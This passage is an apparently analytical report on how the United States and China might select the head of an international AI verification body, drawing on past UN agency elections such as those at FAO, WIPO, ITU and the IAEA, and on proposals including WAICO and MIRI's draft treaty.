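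He does not discuss who would run the unit. If it were part of the UN Secretariat, the Secretary-General would normally appoint its head, as happened at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2019. The two governments would then lobby the Secretary-General instead of contesting an election. Each can veto the choice of Secretary-General, so a Secretary-General would have good reason to avoid an appointment that either found intolerable. The unit would also be easy to ignore, since its access would depend on the companies' goodwill.

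### Research on verification and draft treaties

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by researchers from the United States, China and other countries, is the most direct treatment of verification between the two powers. It draws on past cooperation and examines how to turn broad aims into checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

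Their summary concerns methods and proposes no organization or head, but the choice of method would affect how much a head mattered. If inspectors had to enter laboratories and interview staff, the head would decide whom to send, when to go and how to word the findings. If the evidence came mainly from mathematical proofs or from monitoring equipment in data centres, each government could examine it, and the head would have less to decide. Somebody would still have to judge ambiguous results and rule on complaints about access.

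Two countries can also verify an agreement without an international body, and so without electing a director-general. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites, and officials from both sides met in a commission to deal with disputes. The same arrangement could work for an AI agreement limited to the United States and China, but other countries would depend on what the two chose to tell them.

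Draft treaties go further than the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train models and prohibit dangerous research. Its members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. It was written by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The team admits that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

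A coalition of this kind would give its head far more sensitive information than any UN agency holds, including where the United States and China each keep their most advanced chips. Because the two countries would lead it jointly, neither could realistically install its own national over the other's objection, whatever the formal voting rule. They would have to agree on a third-country candidate or divide the top posts.

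Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article for the legal site Just Security, that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An international audit system would need an agreed way to appoint the auditors and their supervisors.

| Body or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Who chooses its leaders | United States | China |
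|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Agreement signed, not yet operating in July | Council elects its chairperson; no head of the Secretariat named at the signing | Outside | Founder and host |
| UN scientific panel | Working | General Assembly appoints members, who elect two co-chairs | Voted against the first members | Voted for them |
| OpenAI's proposal | Idea | Not specified | Would lead | Would be a member |
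| Accascina's evaluation unit | Idea | Not specified; the Secretary-General appoints most senior UN staff | Companies would give access voluntarily | Companies would give access voluntarily |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Draft by researchers | The two leading members would have to agree in practice | Joint leader | Joint leader |

### The positions of the two governments

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At least while this policy lasts, the United States would object to a UN inspectorate for AI even if an American ran it.

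The administration does not oppose all verification. The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The system would use AI to check compliance with that ban rather than inspect AI itself, and he did not offer to open American AI companies to inspectors. The offer suggests that Washington finds verification easier to accept when it leads the work.

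China says it prefers to govern AI through the UN. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution for this purpose. The Chinese government submitted the text again to a UN commission in November 2025, as *Contribution by China* (2025). The initiative calls for dialogue, equal weight on development and security, and a larger voice for developing countries. It also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which could become an argument against intrusive inspections.

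China has weakened its claim to put the UN first by founding WAICO outside the UN. Chinese officials say the organization will support the UN and explore cooperation with it. Guterres accepted this description, at least in public, when he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, which applies to China's role in WAICO as well as to American companies.

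The summer's meetings brought the two governments no closer, a conclusion reflected in the title of the Brookings background paper *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should remain under human control and criticized governments that used national security too broadly to justify their AI policies. The Decoder took the criticism as a reference to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

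Direct contacts between the United States and China have gone somewhat better. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

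After that meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). This minor difference in names suggests that the two governments had not fully agreed on what they would discuss.

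Neither the channel nor the dialogue needs an international head, since each government can appoint its own officials. That made both easier to agree on than an organization would have been. If the talks led to commitments that each side wanted to check, the two governments would have to decide whether to inspect each other directly or have a third party do it.

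## What the contests have in common, and how one over an AI verification body could run

If the United States and China handed inspections to an international organization, they would first have to agree on how to choose its head. Their behaviour in earlier selections is the best guide to what each would try. The IAEA's 2009 selection is relevant alongside the three agency elections because leaked cables show whom Washington wanted as chief inspector.

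| | FAO 2019 | WIPO 2020 | ITU 2022 | IAEA 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate | Whole membership, 191 votes | Committee of 83, then the full membership | Whole membership, 172 voting | Board of 35, two-thirds needed |
| Candidates on the first ballot | China, France, Georgia | Singapore, China, Ghana, Colombia, Peru | United States, Russia | Japan, South Africa |
| Washington backed | Georgia, or France if better placed | Singapore | Its own candidate | Japan |
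| Beijing backed | Its own candidate | Its own candidate | Not public | Not public; rumoured to lean towards South Africa |
| Reported inducements and threats | Debt relief for Cameroon, Belt and Road money, threats to South American exports | American threats to cut aid and loans | No specific allegation | No specific allegation |
| Result | China, 108 votes to 71 and 12 | Singapore, 55 to 28 | United States, 139 to 25 | Japan, 23 to 11, after an earlier deadlock |
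| Next election | Unopposed in 2023 | Won 81 to 2 in 2026 | Unopposed in 2026 | Second term by acclamation in 2013 |

None of the four winners faced a serious challenger at the next election. A power that loses the first election can therefore expect the winner to stay for eight years or more, unless it can remove them. A long tenure would matter more at a new AI body, where the first head would hire most of the staff and write the working procedures.

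The inducements in the table, including the threat to South American exports, are all allegations. *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations* (Lam and Fung, 2021) repeats a claim by Lynch and Gramer that China threatened to block key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay if they did not vote for Qu. That threat would have been expensive for China to carry out, because the trade war was already forcing it to buy more of its soya and cereals outside the United States.

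### The size of the electorate

Some political scientists have expected China to have the most influence where only a few governments choose the head. Lam and Fung noticed that China's record did not fit this expectation. Qu won a vote of FAO's whole membership, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of Ethiopia, whom China preferred for the World Health Organization (WHO), won the same kind of vote in 2017. China's candidate then lost in WIPO's smaller committee.

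Two other results do not fit the reversed pattern. A Council of 36 members, including the United States, chose Liu Fang to head ICAO. At the ITU, an American won a vote of the whole membership by a much wider margin than Qu's.

The mix of governments in the electorate probably matters more than their number. The United States and its closest partners had a much larger share of the seats on WIPO's committee than they have at FAO. If all of them voted for Tang, the rest of the committee split almost evenly. With the same split among the other members of an FAO-sized body, he would have won about 116 to 78. Having a committee vote would then have widened his margin without changing the winner, provided that its African, Asian and Latin American members were typical of their regions.

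The voting rule may also affect who wins. *Mediating power?* examines the nationality of the heads of 69 international organizations between 1970 and 2017, and finds that powerful countries were better at placing their nationals where a majority vote chose the head. FAO and the ITU fit this finding. The IAEA is also consistent with it, since its Board needs a two-thirds vote to elect a head, no American has led the agency since 1961, and no Chinese national ever has. WIPO fits less well, because its committee decides by simple majority and passed over the Chinese candidate.

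### Whether the opposition was united

Vote-splitting alone did not decide the FAO, WIPO or ITU elections, although a united campaign might have persuaded more governments before the vote. At the FAO, Qu faced two rivals but received 25 more votes than both combined. At WIPO, Tang was Wang's only opponent on the final ballot and won, but he already had nearly twice as many votes as Wang when five candidates were still running. At the ITU, governments that did not want an American had a single alternative, and he got 25 votes.

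Unity matters more when the result is close. In 2011 the former Spanish foreign minister Miguel Ángel Moratinos lost the FAO post to José Graziano da Silva by four votes, so three governments changing sides would have reversed the result. Infobae's *España insiste en la candidatura de Planas para la FAO* (2026) reports that Spain has a plan in case all three EU candidates are still running in 2027. Their governments would agree beforehand that the candidates with less support would withdraw after the first ballot.

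Such an agreement would have been useless in 2019, when Qu won on the first ballot. It is more likely to help in 2027 because Turkey and Angola are also running, which makes a first-ballot majority harder to reach. The 2027 election will be a better test of whether unity helps than 2019 was, especially if Washington or Beijing openly takes a side.

### Third-country winners and outside events

A candidate doesn't need to come from a third country to win, and coming from one isn't enough. Tang, Amano and Grossi were all third-country candidates, as were the winners at ICAO and UNIDO in 2021. But Qu, who is Chinese, beat a Frenchwoman and a Georgian, and Bogdan-Martin, who is American, also won.

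The Heritage Foundation's commentary *6 Upcoming U.N. Elections That Could Impact U.S. Interests* credits American effort for the different results at FAO and WIPO, arguing that Washington engaged "strongly at the highest levels" for Tang but had not done so at FAO. The ITU result fits this explanation too. But Heritage wanted the government to campaign harder in future elections, so it had a reason to credit campaigning. Tang and Bogdan-Martin were also stronger candidates than Kirvalidze, whom even the American non-paper did not praise, so it is hard to separate the effect of American effort from that of the candidates' quality.

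A third-country candidate can also be China's choice. Lam and Fung argue that a government unable to place its own national will support someone from a country with similar views. They found that countries whose votes in the UN General Assembly moved closer to China's gained more leadership posts. One possible reason is Chinese lobbying, and another is that many of the governments that vote with China are developing countries, which have been pressing for a greater share of the top posts anyway.

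These are hard to tell apart in the WHO race. In the month before Tedros's election, China offered free cataract surgery to African countries and pledged another $100 billion to the Belt and Road. But African governments had their own reasons to want an African to lead the WHO, and China had reasons for the pledges besides the election.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest case of an outside event affecting a result, but Russia's 73 votes for a Council seat at the same conference suggest that it does not explain all of Bogdan-Martin's margin. The trade war between the United States and China explains less, since China won the FAO election and lost the WIPO election while it was under way. It may have hurt Wang, the WIPO candidate, more than China's FAO candidate because the American complaint concerned intellectual property, which is WIPO's subject.

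### How much so few elections can prove

Three contests are too few to separate these four explanations, since each could be present or absent, giving 16 possible combinations. The ballots were secret, so it is also unknown which governments changed their minds. These races drew attention because the two powers were interested in them, and quieter successions, such as those at ICAO and UNIDO, might point to different explanations.

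The larger studies address other questions. *Mediating power?* tracks the nationality of heads rather than contests between Washington and Beijing, and Lam and Fung's analysis covers many kinds of leadership post besides the top one. The evidence is thinnest for agencies that deal with international security, the kind most relevant here. Fung and Lam noted in their 2021 study of UN staffing that China had yet to lead one.

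### What would be different at an AI verification body

Few countries have companies that develop the most advanced AI, so most members of a verification body would be choosing inspectors who would rarely or never inspect them. Their governments would still care whether the body made the world safer, but a government with nothing at stake in a particular inspection can more easily trade its vote for something else.

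The United States and China would be the main states under inspection, so the head of the body would be judging the governments that had competed hardest over the post. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of the weaknesses in current AI governance, warns that verification loses legitimacy whenever its results enter a political process dominated by great powers. This problem would be worse if the person announcing the results owed the job to one of those powers.

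Either country could also refuse to join, and a body without both could not check the most important agreement, one between the two of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international AI agency that would eventually carry out inspections, lists three things that could wreck the plan: the general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to American-led controls on chip exports, and fears of Chinese espionage in the United States and allied countries.

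Companies could resist too. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have a similar fear about inspectors reading their code, and would want to know who was in charge of the inspectors.

The last difference is the expertise inspectors need. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that inspectors who assess what an AI system can do must be as capable as its developers. There are few such people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute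 to the research it would restrict. Many of them presumably work in the United States or China, so even a head from a neutral country would have to recruit from the two rivals.

### Hypothetical selection 1: a vote among 120 states

Suppose 120 states join the body and all of them vote, with one vote each, so a candidate needs 61 votes to become head. Suppose the members include two large groups. One is the United States, the EU's 27 countries and the eight other close American partners on WIPO's committee, 36 in all. The other is the 37 states that had signed WAICO's founding agreement by the end of July 2026.

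If each group voted as a bloc, 47 governments would remain. The American side's candidate would need 25 of them, and the Chinese side's candidate would need 24. In practice neither group would vote as a bloc. WAICO's signatories include Georgia, whose candidate Washington preferred at FAO, and at least 20 members of the Group of 77 did not vote for Qu in 2019 although the group had endorsed him. If ten WAICO signatories voted for the American side's candidate, that candidate would need 15 of the other 47.

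A Chinese or American candidate has the best chance under majority voting, as the elections of Qu and Bogdan-Martin showed. China would probably nominate its own candidate if its diplomats counted nearly 61 votes, and otherwise back someone from a friendly developing country. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so if it took part at all, it would more likely support an ally's candidate than nominate an American.

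Inducements would probably work best on the uncommitted 47 and on candidates who might withdraw, since a withdrawal, unlike a secret vote, is public. Both governments would probably offer them. Besides debt relief and aid, these could include access to advanced chips, computing power and training, which many countries want and cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2019 Schaefer advised the United States to counter Chinese pressure on voters with its own influence and assistance.

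The United States lost the contest at FAO, but it kept an American deputy there and almost tripled its voluntary contributions. The loser at an AI body could do far more damage by turning inspectors away or leaving. Researchers have found that governments are more likely to withdraw from organizations where a majority can outvote them. A vote of the whole membership would choose a head quickly, but it would make it harder to keep both powers in the organization.

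### Hypothetical selection 2: a nominating committee

In this version, a committee of 30 members picks one candidate by a majority of 16, and the full membership of 120 then accepts or rejects the choice. If the committee had the same balance as the whole membership, the American partners and the WAICO signatories would have nine seats each, and either side's candidate would need seven of the other 12 votes. If one group held 11 seats and the other seven, the larger group would need five of the 12 and the smaller group nine. The two governments would therefore start fighting over committee seats during the treaty negotiations, before anyone had announced a candidacy.

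Going by the WIPO precedent, Washington would look for a candidate like Tang, with technical experience and from a country that worked with both powers, and would encourage its allies to withdraw their own candidates. After Wang lost by 55 votes to 28, China would have good reason not to nominate its own national. It could do better by uniting developing countries behind one person. In the first ballot at WIPO, Wang got only 19 votes, while the candidates from Ghana, Colombia and Peru got 27 between them.

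A campaign that needs only 16 votes can spend more on each, although it still couldn't check how members voted in a secret ballot. Offers of jobs would also help. A candidate who trails after the first ballot can still influence some supporters for an hour or two, and may accept a senior post in return for withdrawing. Three of Tang's defeated or withdrawn rivals became assistant directors general, although there is no evidence that he promised them anything.

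The loser could ask the full membership to reject the nominee. Rejection would take 61 votes if everyone took part, and would send the choice back to the committee. Nobody tried this against Tang. China had strong reasons to accept him, because its companies rely on WIPO's services and it kept a deputy's post. If an AI body only carried out inspections, the losing country would have much less to lose by refusing to accept the winner. The body's founders could change that by having it also provide something both countries wanted, such as shared security warnings or a safety certificate that opened foreign markets.

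### Hypothetical selection 3: a board of 35 that needs two-thirds

As at the IAEA, electing a head would take 24 of the 35 votes and 12 could block a candidate, so neither power would have much reason to nominate its own national. Washington would probably support an ally's national, as it supported Amano in 2009. China might prefer someone from a developing country, though the only sign of such a preference in 2009 is a rumour in an American cable.

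A candidate's backers would have reason to offer inducements for abstentions, because abstentions lower the number of votes the candidate needs. If one member abstains, 23 votes are enough, as they were for Amano in July 2009. With two abstentions the requirement falls to 22, and with five it falls to 20. A government that did not want to be seen supporting an American or Chinese favourite might still agree to abstain, and could describe this at home as neutrality. Inducements would therefore concentrate on the last few undecided governments, as Rauf feared at the IAEA.

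A power that commands 12 votes can block the other side's candidate until that side proposes someone else. The IAEA's deadlock lasted only from March to July 2009, and ElBaradei stayed in office throughout. A new AI body would have no incumbent, so a similar delay could leave it unable to start work unless its treaty provided for an interim head.

The losing power could also try to remove the head later, as Washington removed José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002. A rule that counted abstentions against dismissal would have protected him, since only 48 of the 98 governments that took part voted to dismiss him.

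### Hypothetical selection 4: the consent of both powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty comes closest to this rule. Its executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council would appoint a director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person.

Neither government would accept the other's national, so each would propose people from countries it trusted and reject the other's candidates. Someone like Tang could plausibly be chosen, since Singapore works with both and China came to accept him. Aid to small countries would not help either government, because those countries would have no say. The two governments would bargain with each other instead, perhaps over a deputy's post or an unrelated trade dispute. Candidates might also give private assurances, as Amano reportedly did to American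 diplomats in 2009.

The best available test of a consent rule is the selection of the next UN Secretary-General, in which five countries have vetoes. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan had 11 supporters and four opponents among the Security Council's 15 members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. She would have won a majority vote, but two of her opponents were permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh had eight supporters, but only one permanent member opposed her, so she was arguably closer to the post.

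Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no provision for a failure to agree on a new Secretary-General. The Straits Times reported in *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) that by 19 November officials were drafting plans for an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term. A treaty for an AI verification body could avoid this improvisation by stating who would act as head if its members could not agree on one.

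Two veto holders should be easier to satisfy than five, but they would lose the secrecy of the Security Council's straw polls, which lets a permanent member drop an objection without embarrassment. Each would know that the other had blocked its candidate, and no other member would have the standing to broker a compromise.

A director-general could offend one power and keep the job, because the other could veto a recall. But either power could refuse a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have reason to go easy on both. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

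Small and security-related organizations typically decide by unanimity, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* by Forethought, a research group. Unanimity makes states more willing to join and comply, but it slows decisions. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* adds that vetoes and exit clauses tend to substitute for each other. Among the organizations it covers, 41 percent of those that decide by unanimity have an exit clause, compared with 57 percent of those that decide by majority with equal votes.

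Of the four rules, the United States and China would most probably accept this one for a body that inspected them, since either can stay out until it gets a rule it likes. They might agree to a two-thirds board if they were confident of finding 12 allies on it. Either seems unlikely to accept a simple majority.

### A fifth possibility: two bodies

The two governments could also avoid the choice by each leading a separate organization. China already has WAICO, and the United States could build on the network of AI safety institutes that it and its allies launched in 2024. Each side could then choose a head without much trouble, as has happened at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States has not joined and which has had only Chinese presidents.

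The two sides would then compete for members by offering training, technology and market access to governments that joined. Many would join both bodies, as Serbia and Brazil already belong to WAICO and to the mostly Western partnership on AI. But neither body would have inspectors in the other side's laboratories, so verification would not cover the United States and China, where it is most needed.

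The two governments would have to watch each other by other means. The American and Soviet arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence rather than inspectors on the ground, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its owners are training there. Two bodies would also give each government a friendly inspectorate to cite when the other accused it of cheating.

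If the two bodies later wanted to merge or recognize each other's inspections, their members would again face the question of a common head, this time with two incumbents.

### A third-country head with a deputy from each power

The obvious compromise for a single body is a head from a third country with one American and one Chinese deputy. WIPO has worked roughly this way since 2020, and neither power contested Tang's reappointment.

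Arias and Hulvey's survey experiment, *China's Leadership of IOs* (2024), offers some support. They asked people in Brazil and France about the UN under different leadership. Chinese leadership made the UN seem less legitimate, as they had expected. To their surprise, American leadership did too. The experiment measured public opinion of the UN, not governments' opinion of an inspectorate. But an inspectorate depends even more than the UN on people believing its findings, so the same suspicion would probably hurt it more.

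A third-country head would also spare both governments an awkward argument, since each tends to see the other's nationals as agents of their government and its own as public servants. In a 2020 editorial, *China should not be denied its rightful role in leadership at UN*, the South China Morning Post saw "an element of hypocrisy" in American efforts to keep Chinese candidates out.

The objection is that the rivalry would simply move down to deputy and other senior posts, and there is good evidence for this. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) published a count of seven Chinese deputy directors-general in the UN system at the time of Tang's election, when China also led four agencies. Washington's long effort to fill the ILO's deputy post and Brazil's complaint about WIPO's senior posts also support the objection. The statistical study that linked leadership posts to extra staff for a country counted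 deputies as leaders too.

Reserved posts can also lower the quality of senior staff. In *Who should lead international institutions?*, the Blavatnik School of Government argues that governments press heads to give senior jobs to people who may not be the strongest candidates, and that a good head refuses. Reserving a deputy's post for each power would write that pressure into the rules and give the head two deputies who could not easily be dismissed.

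Still, the head of an inspectorate signs the findings and decides where inspectors go, so a partisan deputy could do much less harm than a partisan head if the deputies ran administration, training and technical services. The main risk would be leaks, since a deputy who saw the inspection plans could warn the government at home. The head would have to keep those plans from both deputies, even if the two governments disliked it.

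Arias and Hulvey's other findings suggest that staff are harder to steer than the objection implies. Across 12,481 projects at 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022, they found that having a Chinese head did little to direct projects towards China's partners or away from its rivals. In a separate experiment with staff of international organizations, neither the leader's nationality nor stated priorities biased their decisions. But these staff were handling aid and similar projects. Inspectors deciding whether the United States or China had broken an agreement would face far greater pressure, and some would expect to return to jobs in one of those countries.

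The budget is harder to protect. The United States has used its contribution as leverage at both the ILO and the OPCW. WIPO's patent fees protect it from such pressure, but an AI inspectorate could not safely rely on inspection fees, because most would come from American and Chinese companies, whose governments could order them not to pay. If every member had to deposit several years' dues in advance, the head could withstand a dispute for longer, though a government could still refuse to refill the fund.

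The objection is therefore right that the rivalry would move to deputies and dues, but the case for a third-country head still holds. Those disputes can be settled by dividing posts and payments, while only one person at a time can hold the top post. The arrangement would work best with rules on who writes the findings. Excluding all Americans and Chinese from the inspection teams would remove much of the expertise, so mixed teams are more realistic. Each inspector could have the right to publish a dissent, which would make it harder for a head, a deputy or a government to change a finding quietly.
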